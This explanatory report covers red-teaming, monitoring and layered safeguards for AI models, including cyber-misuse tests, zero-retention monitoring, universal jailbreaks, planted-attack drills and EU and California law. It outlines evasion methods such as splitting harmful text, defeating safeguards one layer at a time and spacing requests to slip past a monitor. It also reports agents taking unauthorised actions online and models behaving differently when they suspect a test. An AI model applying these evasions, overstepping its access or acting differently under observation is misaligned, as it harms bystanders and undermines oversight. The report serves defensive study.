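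In a September 2026 test of six models, Scale AI, which sells red teaming, compared how often open and closed models help with cyberattacks (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The test used 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if its content was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

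One open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the roughly 1,850 prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

The gap is too wide for judging errors to explain easily, but 44% may not be typical of open-weight models. Oathout and colleagues call this the "leading" open-weight model, which may mean only that it had the most violations of the six. Each prompt was a single message, although the same post advises testing models as agents that write and run code, because attackers use them that way. Real attackers could retry a refused request or retrain the open model, so its true rate could be much higher than 44%. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in showing that models need red teaming.

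Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain a port scanner, a common tool that finds ports on a network that accept connections. The developer who asked loses help, while an attacker turns to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for basic questions but less so for difficult attacks, where the permissive model may not be good enough to replace the closed one.

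### Customers who leave no logs

Many businesses use AI under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot later compare conversations.

Some attacks become visible only when separate conversations or sessions are compared. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session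 to the next.

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep data from businesses' use of its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

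Even with thirty days of records, a monitor can miss a patient attacker. Suppose it raises an alert when an account makes three mildly suspicious requests, none of which would trigger an alert alone. An attacker who spaces the requests 16 days apart will never have more than two on record at once.

Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It entered public beta in November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the main idea is for the customer to store the conversations and Anthropic's software to monitor them.

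Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own records.

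According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards itself, and the data stays within its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

"Zero data retention" in this arrangement means that Anthropic retains nothing. The conversations still exist, and the customer has to protect them.

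The system is best suited to cases where the customer is the victim, for instance when a thief uses the customer's access key or an agent breaks into a database that its user never asked it to touch. The customer's staff may judge these alerts better than Anthropic could, since they can ask a colleague whether a suspicious request was part of an authorised security test. But if the customer is misusing the model, the alert goes to the wrong people. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should make such misuse less common but cannot rule it out.

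Because Anthropic does not train classifiers on these conversations, it would lack the examples it needs for a quick update if a new jailbreak appeared only there. An attacker who spread the work across several companies might also be harder to notice, because each company would hold only part of the record.

OpenAI's rival system, Private Safety Processing, sends the alert to OpenAI. Axios reported in August that the company was testing it with early customers. Customers can keep their data on their own infrastructure or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys they control. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts and answers behind it. OpenAI can therefore act when the customer is the attacker, but it will find false alarms harder to recognise without the conversation.

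### What a search cannot reproduce

Somebody must describe a failure before an automated search can look for it, and few red teams would have thought of the fraudulent dating apps. Classifiers have a similar limit, since their developers decide what to look for. But real use produces other evidence, such as complaints from victims and tips from outside investigators. An operator that has kept its logs can also search them again once somebody has identified the harm, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity test runs.

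An operator can foresee more harms by asking more kinds of people. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. A tester in Lagos may recognise a local scam that a team in Seattle would not think to try. Such programmes reduce the number of harms an operator fails to foresee, though nobody can measure how many remain.

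Harms that develop slowly are hard to test for, even when people expect them. Suppose a companion chatbot makes one user in 10,000 dangerously dependent on it, but only after six months of daily use. A trial with 1,000 volunteers would delay the release by six months and have only about a 10% chance of including such a person. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30,000 volunteers. It would also need a comparison group, because some people would have become isolated or distressed without the chatbot. After release, a service with 10 million daily users would have about 1,000 cases.

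More computing power does not solve the problem of testing for harms that develop over months. A developer can use language models to simulate six months of user conversations in an hour, but the simulated users will change only in the ways the models have learned to imitate. Monitoring real users takes as long as the harm takes to appear, and it requires records that link each person's conversations over months.

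Agents are hard to test for a different reason. A realistic test can harm bystanders, as happened when Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test by AISI. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its cyber safeguards.

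Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. A company's real network contains years of forgotten settings, other people's emails and connections to suppliers, and a copy will miss many of them. An agent may also behave differently in a copy. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it concluded that the company it had entered was real. In a closed simulation it might have continued, and the testers would have overestimated the danger. If a model behaved well because it suspected a test, they would underestimate it.

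Some live tests are safe enough to run. For example, OpenAI could let GPT-Red attack its office vending machine because the worst outcome was a few mispriced snacks. A bank, however, cannot let a red team make its payment agent send real money to strangers. It can test with dummy accounts, but for the parts of the system it cannot copy, it has to limit what the agent may do and watch the first real transactions closely.

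### Who can search and who can watch

Access to a system and its traffic varies with a person's role.

| Role | Active search | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Full access | Its users' traffic, within the limits of retention agreements |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Full access | Only services it runs itself |
| Business using a hosted model | The product it has built, if the provider's terms allow | Its own staff, users and agents |
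| Outside researcher | The public product, or a downloaded open-weight model | None |
| Government tester | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Normally none |

Outside researchers can contribute a great deal to the search for weaknesses, but only the operator can check its logs to see whether anyone is already using one. Researchers' tests also resemble attacks, so a classifier may block them. Zhidongxi reported a 97% block rate for Anvil with Claude's safeguards on. At that rate, an outsider with the same program would need to start about 33 sessions for each one that ran without a block, and might lose the account first.

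The safeguards that hinder an honest researcher would also hinder a criminal, so they are working as intended. But a criminal can open new accounts with stolen identities, which an honest researcher usually will not do. Developers can reduce the burden on researchers by giving vetted testers a model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic gave government teams at AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early versions of its classifiers and models with varying levels of protection, including some with none. A tester could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to get past one safeguard after another. Anthropic also gave the teams internal documentation, a list of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores on their attacks. Anthropic and the teams were in contact every day at critical stages.

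The teams found several universal jailbreaks. Some disguised harmful text or divided it into pieces that looked harmless. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the same class of weakness open. The teams also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic says the deeper access made more sophisticated discoveries possible. That is plausible, but the same people did not repeat the search without the access, so nobody can separate its effect from their skill. AISI's later automated attack also succeeded without access to the classifiers' scores. Good access probably saves testers time, which is scarce just before a release. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and the access Anthropic lists does not include customers' conversations.

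### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI models separately from the systems that people build with them, and its strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which is a form of active search. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

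The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested technical standards for these models. It directs developers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

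The Act requires post-market monitoring for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must collect and analyse information on how the system performs throughout its life. This monitoring covers ordinary errors as well as attacks.

The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems because the necessary standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a written plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

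These duties may not apply to older systems for years. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The same amendment banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not designed for this but foreseeably does it, the provider must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. How much correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the European Union gives open-source releases as an example. This allows for the fact that a provider cannot repair a downloaded copy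 as it would a hosted service.

Testing for this kind of failure could be a crime, because a successful test creates illegal material. Under the amendment, the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence. Testers' legal protection therefore still depends on the country they work in.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers of the largest models, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers only grave events, such as someone being killed or injured because a developer lost control of a model, so developers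 would not have to report most of the misuse that monitoring finds.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that does little monitoring will discover fewer incidents. The developer of an open-weight model would usually have to learn of an incident from a victim, the police or the news.

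## How does continuous probing fit into a layered defence?

An operator that can both search and monitor usually runs several safeguards at once, such as training the model to refuse, checking messages with classifiers, limiting what an agent can do and reviewing accounts afterwards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a common comparison of such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which every slice has holes and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. The value of the layers depends on how often that happens, which an operator can find out by attacking them.

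### Three layers with a shared blind spot

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose half of each layer's misses fall in a blind spot common to all three, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same examples. The blind spot covers 5% of attacks, all of which get through. Each layer also misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, but these add only 0.014% of all attacks to those that get past all three layers. In total, about 5% of attacks get through, fifty times as many as before.

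A fourth layer with the same blind spot as the others would barely reduce the share of attacks that get past every layer, but one that missed half of all attacks for unrelated reasons would cut that share to 2.5%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real safeguards miss the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and four others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, which is about the rate expected if their misses were independent.

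Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln J / ln g.

Here *J* is the share of attacks that get past the whole stack, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. In the invented example, the three layers with a shared blind spot are equivalent to ln 0.05 / ln 0.1, or 1.3 layers. By Yang's stricter count, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies shared nearly as many misses as judges from the same company.

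A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the defence as a whole. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, so an operator that tested only that layer would have counted the pack as a clear improvement. But the extra rules caught nothing that had got past any three of the judges.

These results come from a fixed collection of actions, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Somebody who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection covering subjects they were not designed for. Simple rules are therefore useful alongside a model-based judge but a poor replacement for one.

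### Attacking the whole stack and each layer

Testing each layer separately can underestimate how often the full stack will fail. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. They ran a separate search against each of six safeguards and predicted that the full stack would fail on the requests for which all six searches had succeeded. This gave a predicted failure rate of 47.3%, but the stack failed on 57.3% of requests when they attacked it as a whole.

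Part of this gap is probably due to luck, because the prediction counts a request as blocked if any one of the six searches happened to fail, even if another attempt would have succeeded. The best single safeguard failed on 64.7% of requests, so stacking all six helped, but by less than half as much as predicted from the separate tests. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger member of each pair did alone. Vicuna is an old and weakly protected model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the same error can affect any prediction that combines separate tests.

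The operator still has to test each layer separately, because a working layer can hide a broken one. Suppose three independent layers each let through about 10% of attacks, so that 0.1% pass the whole stack. If one layer stops working, that share rises to 1%, and there is still a 37% chance that none of 100 test attacks on the whole stack would succeed. If the operator ran the same 100 attacks on the broken layer alone, all of them would succeed instead of the usual 10 or so.

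Testing layers separately also imitates attackers who defeat them one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues, who broke a series of safeguards this way. Suppose an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get past each of three layers. If the system's replies reveal which layer stopped an attempt, the attacker can get past them in turn with about 3,000 attempts. Without that information, the attacker would have to pass all three at once by luck, which would take about a billion attempts. Operators should therefore check whether their error messages and response times reveal which layer stopped an attempt.

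Some attacks also take longer than a typical test. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. An operator whose agent has a memory needs to plant test content in one session and look for its effect in another.

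### What search and monitoring give each other

Active search supplies monitoring with examples of attacks that no user has tried yet. According to TechInformed, OpenAI used the attacks it found against its browser agent to adjust its monitoring and retrain the agent. ITPro reported that the training prioritised attacks that still worked on the current agent.

Attacks that fail can be useful too. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) built an attacker called TrajRed that measures how far an injection moves an agent towards the attacker's goal. If the goal takes four tool calls in order and the agent makes the first three, the attack scores 0.75. In a simulated Slack workspace, one simple injection never succeeded but moved the agent 24% of the way to the goal on average, which a test that recorded only successes would have missed.

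Zhu and Yang then stored the most dangerous runs as examples of attacks in the memory of a monitor, TrajGuard. TrajGuard checks each tool call before the agent makes it, and each piece of outside content before the agent reads it. On tasks kept out of the memory, it cut TrajRed's success rate from 41.8% to 0.0%, while the agent completed 52.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 54.0%. Zhu and Yang did not adapt TrajRed to TrajGuard, so the 0.0% applies only to attacks designed for an unguarded agent.

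Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the company divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into production could take days. Here too, the later attackers were not working against the new classifier.

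Monitoring also helps active search, since an operator can give its automated attacker suspicious or failed attempts from its logs as starting points. OpenAI already tests its monitors on real traffic. Its test set for GPT-5.6 includes borderline cases from users and conversations that the company's investigators want the system to catch.

If searches start only from traffic that the monitor flagged, they will cover variations on attacks the monitor already detects, which can reinforce its blind spots. The operator should also start some searches from unflagged conversations, victims' complaints and strategies suggested by outsiders.

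### Planted attacks

A monitor protects users only if the system logs the attack, the classifier flags it, and a person or program responds. If these steps work 99%, 90% and 80% of the time, the operator acts on about 71% of attacks. Monitoring fails if any one of these steps fails, whereas an attack on a layered defence must get past every layer to succeed.

An operator can test the whole process with planted attacks, which are harmless imitations sent along the same route as real traffic. The Hacker News (2026) lists several scenarios from OpenAI's work on prompt injection that would suit such a test, such as forwarding an access key, making a fraudulent payment or turning off two-factor authentication. In a drill, the key would be a dummy and the payment would go to an account the operator owns. Reviewers should not know which alerts are drills, but a supervisor needs a list so that nobody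 calls the police or trains a classifier on the wrong data.

The operator can record how many planted attacks reached the logs, how many raised an alert and how long staff took to stop each one. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose this last measure, the time to contain an attack, as a standard metric for agents. Some drills should take place at night and on holidays, since real attacks can happen outside office hours.

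Yang's experiment shows why human review needs testing. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review instead of blocking them. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if the person stops all 47 and 9.8% if nobody responds. Switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and an operator cannot know which is right for its own system without testing its reviewers.

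Planted attacks also help estimate how many real ones go unnoticed. If a monitor catches 30 real attacks in a month and 45 of the 60 planted ones, there were probably about 40 real attacks in total. The number may well be higher, because the operator can plant only attacks it knows about, and the monitor is likely better at catching those.

Anthropic's 2025 report describes something close to such a drill. The company planned to run its monitoring classifiers on its bug bounty participants' traffic to see how well the classifiers identified people getting past its defences. This tests the classifiers against varied and determined attackers, but it tests the staff only if the usual reviewers receive the bounty alerts without a label showing where they came from.

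### How often to probe

Suppose a weakness appears at a random moment, the operator runs a search every *T* days, and each run has an independent chance *p* of finding it. The average wait until the next run is T/2. The average number of runs needed is 1/*p*, so after the next run the operator needs another 1/p − 1 on average, each *T* days apart. If the repair then takes *R* days, the mean exposure window is

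T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + R = T(1/p − 1/2) + R.

The table gives the result for a repair time of five days.

| Interval between runs | Mean exposure if p = 0.2 | Mean exposure if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 410 days | 140 days |
| 30 days | 140 days | 50 days |
| 7 days | 36.5 days | 15.5 days |
| 1 day | 9.5 days | 6.5 days |

Once the runs are daily, repair time accounts for more than half of the exposure. Hourly runs at *p* = 0.2 would reduce the mean exposure only to 5.2 days, so an operator who already runs daily would gain more by repairing faster.

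Mean exposure falls from 410 days to 9.5 mainly because the operator does 90 times as much searching. If the operator split a single quarterly run into 90 equal daily runs, each would have only about a 0.25% chance of finding the weakness, and mean exposure would be about 408 days. If it instead put the effort of 90 full daily runs into one large quarterly run, it would almost certainly find the weakness, and mean exposure would be 50 days. Frequent runs are valuable when each one is fairly likely to succeed, so an operator with a weak search should improve it before running it more often.

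Many weaknesses arrive with a change to the system. A new model, tool, permission or classifier threshold should therefore trigger an extra run straight away, and so should a repair. If each run has a probability *p* = 0.2 of finding a given weakness, ten independent runs immediately after a change would find 89% of the weaknesses it introduced, on average. Extra runs should also follow a newly published jailbreak, an unexplained shift in the monitor's flags or the release of a stronger model that attackers could use.

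Operators may not notice every change to a model that another company supplies. In Yang's study, the supplier answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches of requests with a different model version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the field in each reply that named the model. Operators can log this field and start a new search for weaknesses whenever it changes.

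The formula underestimates exposure if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. Suppose half have a 39% chance of discovery in each run and half have a 1% chance. The average is still 20%, but the mean exposure with daily runs is about 56 days instead of 9.5, because the hard-to-find weaknesses remain for months. If the search cannot find a weakness, running it more often will not end the exposure.

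Repeated runs of an attack tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one attack several times on the unprotected Vicuna model with different random starting points. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests, and the average correlation between the results of two runs was 0.62. At that correlation, if one run fails on a request, the next has about a 28% chance of succeeding, compared with 74% if the runs were independent. Changing the attacker's model, its opening strategies or the people who direct it makes the next run more informative than changing only the random starting point.

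### The safeguards on GPT-5.6

OpenAI protects its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, mainly against misuse for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. It trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, and for biology it trains its classifiers separately "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible way to try to keep both layers from missing the same requests. But Yang's judges came from different companies and still missed many of the same actions, so separate training may not be enough when both layers are language models.

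A monitor checks every conversation in two steps. Fast classifiers look for messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and pass them to a slower model that reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules. In Sol and the mid-sized version, Terra, classifiers also read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while another check determines whether to block it.

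The two steps of the monitor count as one layer in the arithmetic above, because an attack gets through if either step misses it. If each caught 90% of attacks, together they would catch 81%. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole monitor caught 94.8% of the harmful biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will be slow and ineffective. If the monitor's misses were independent, an attacker would have only about a 0.03% chance of getting five harmful cyber messages past it in a row. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a method that got past the monitor once can do so again. OpenAI therefore concentrates its search on universal jailbreaks.

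Other safeguards work over a longer period. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that reach certain levels of risk. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business. Vetted researchers can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

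OpenAI's automated search used 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips or the equivalent, which would be about 80 years on a single A100. The company tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak had barely weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

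This tested the whole stack on realistic tasks, an approach supported by the evidence on shared blind spots. But the 0% comes from repeating one attack after a repair aimed at it. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

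AISI had advantages that a criminal would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers. Its results still show that 700,000 GPU hours of automated search had not come close to finding every universal jailbreak. OpenAI has committed to running automated red teaming continuously while the models are in use. This makes *T* very small, but it does little about jailbreaks for which the automated attacker's *p* is close to zero. OpenAI will need human testers for those, and it says outside testing is continuing.

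### Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 and since

Anthropic's May 2025 report describes an earlier set of layered defences with a narrower purpose. The company requires these protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, once a model might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Part of the defence | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
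|---|---|---|
| Checks during a conversation | Classifiers on prompts and answers | Classifiers on messages and activations, followed by a reasoning model |
| Checks afterwards | More powerful offline classifiers | Searches for patterns across conversations, and account reviews |
| Exceptions | Users vetted by hand | Trusted access programmes for biology and cybersecurity |
| Search before release | Mostly people, plus replayed attacks | People, plus 700,000 GPU hours of automated search |
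| Search after release | A bug bounty and other red teaming | Continuous automated red teaming and outside testers |

Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. It expected to fix many weaknesses within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, and allowed weeks or months for those that needed a new design.

In the report, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available no more than one day in every five to ten. If each one lasted five days before it was fixed, this would allow for a new one every 25 to 50 days. The forecast covers only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search. A private one could last much longer, but Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy one well before the company learned of it.

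Anthropic has since changed much of this stack, adding the exchange classifier and the activation probe. The 2025 report had mentioned classifiers on the model's internals as a possible response if jailbreaks became too common. The largest change is in the search for weaknesses, which relied mostly on people in 2025 and now also uses Anvil.

The 11-month gap in the weapons classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms exposed a weakness in the original plan. The gap began in May 2025, the same month Anthropic promised to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. The 2025 report said Anthropic would treat a period without working output classifiers as worse than one with a public universal jailbreak, if the model answered harmful requests as a result. Continuous probing therefore has to cover every route to the model, including those the operator does not think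 of as products.

### Defences that update themselves

If a program can find attacks continuously, people may not be able to write defences fast enough. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, built a system called HARD that revises an agent's defences when they fail. It changes only the software around the model. The defence consists of a written policy that the agent reads and a set of rules that can block its actions. After a round of attacks, one language model decides which part was responsible for each failure, and another edits that part as little as possible.

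HARD worked well against fixed attacks. With both parts evolving, these attacks succeeded between about 1% and 15% of the time, depending on their type, compared with 20% to 66% against the undefended agent. But an attacker that kept revising its prompts succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 30.1% against the best handwritten defence and 36.1% against no defence. Judging by the percentages, this test probably had 83 cases, and if so, HARD stopped only three more attacks than the handwritten defence.

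Adding a layer could even make HARD worse. Attackers who spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests succeeded 4.8% of the time against the evolved policy alone and 12.1% of the time against the policy and rules together. Ruan and colleagues suggest that because the rules caught the obvious attacks, the policy had fewer failures to learn general lessons from.

An automatic update can also damage the product in a way that ordinary tests miss. When GPT-5.5 wrote the updates against attacks on the agent's memory, the attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 20.3%. The agent still completed 94.9% of tasks when there was no attack, but under attack it completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks, down from 57.8% before the updates. An attacker could therefore have stopped the agent from working just by planting an injection, even one that would fail. Before accepting an automatic update,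 an operator should check that the agent can ignore an attack and finish the job.

The larger danger is that the defence learns to beat one particular attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard model cut the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. An operator that tested the guard only against the main attack would have underestimated the second attacker's success rate by a factor of about six.

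Operators can check whether a defence has overfitted to the attacker used in training by testing it against a separate attacker. If the training attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time and the separate one succeeds 5% of the time, the defence has overfitted. However, operators cannot responsibly ignore the weaknesses the separate attacker finds, and once they train on them, that attacker is no longer an independent test. Operators therefore need a steady supply of new attackers, such as outside teams, bounty participants and programs built on newer models.
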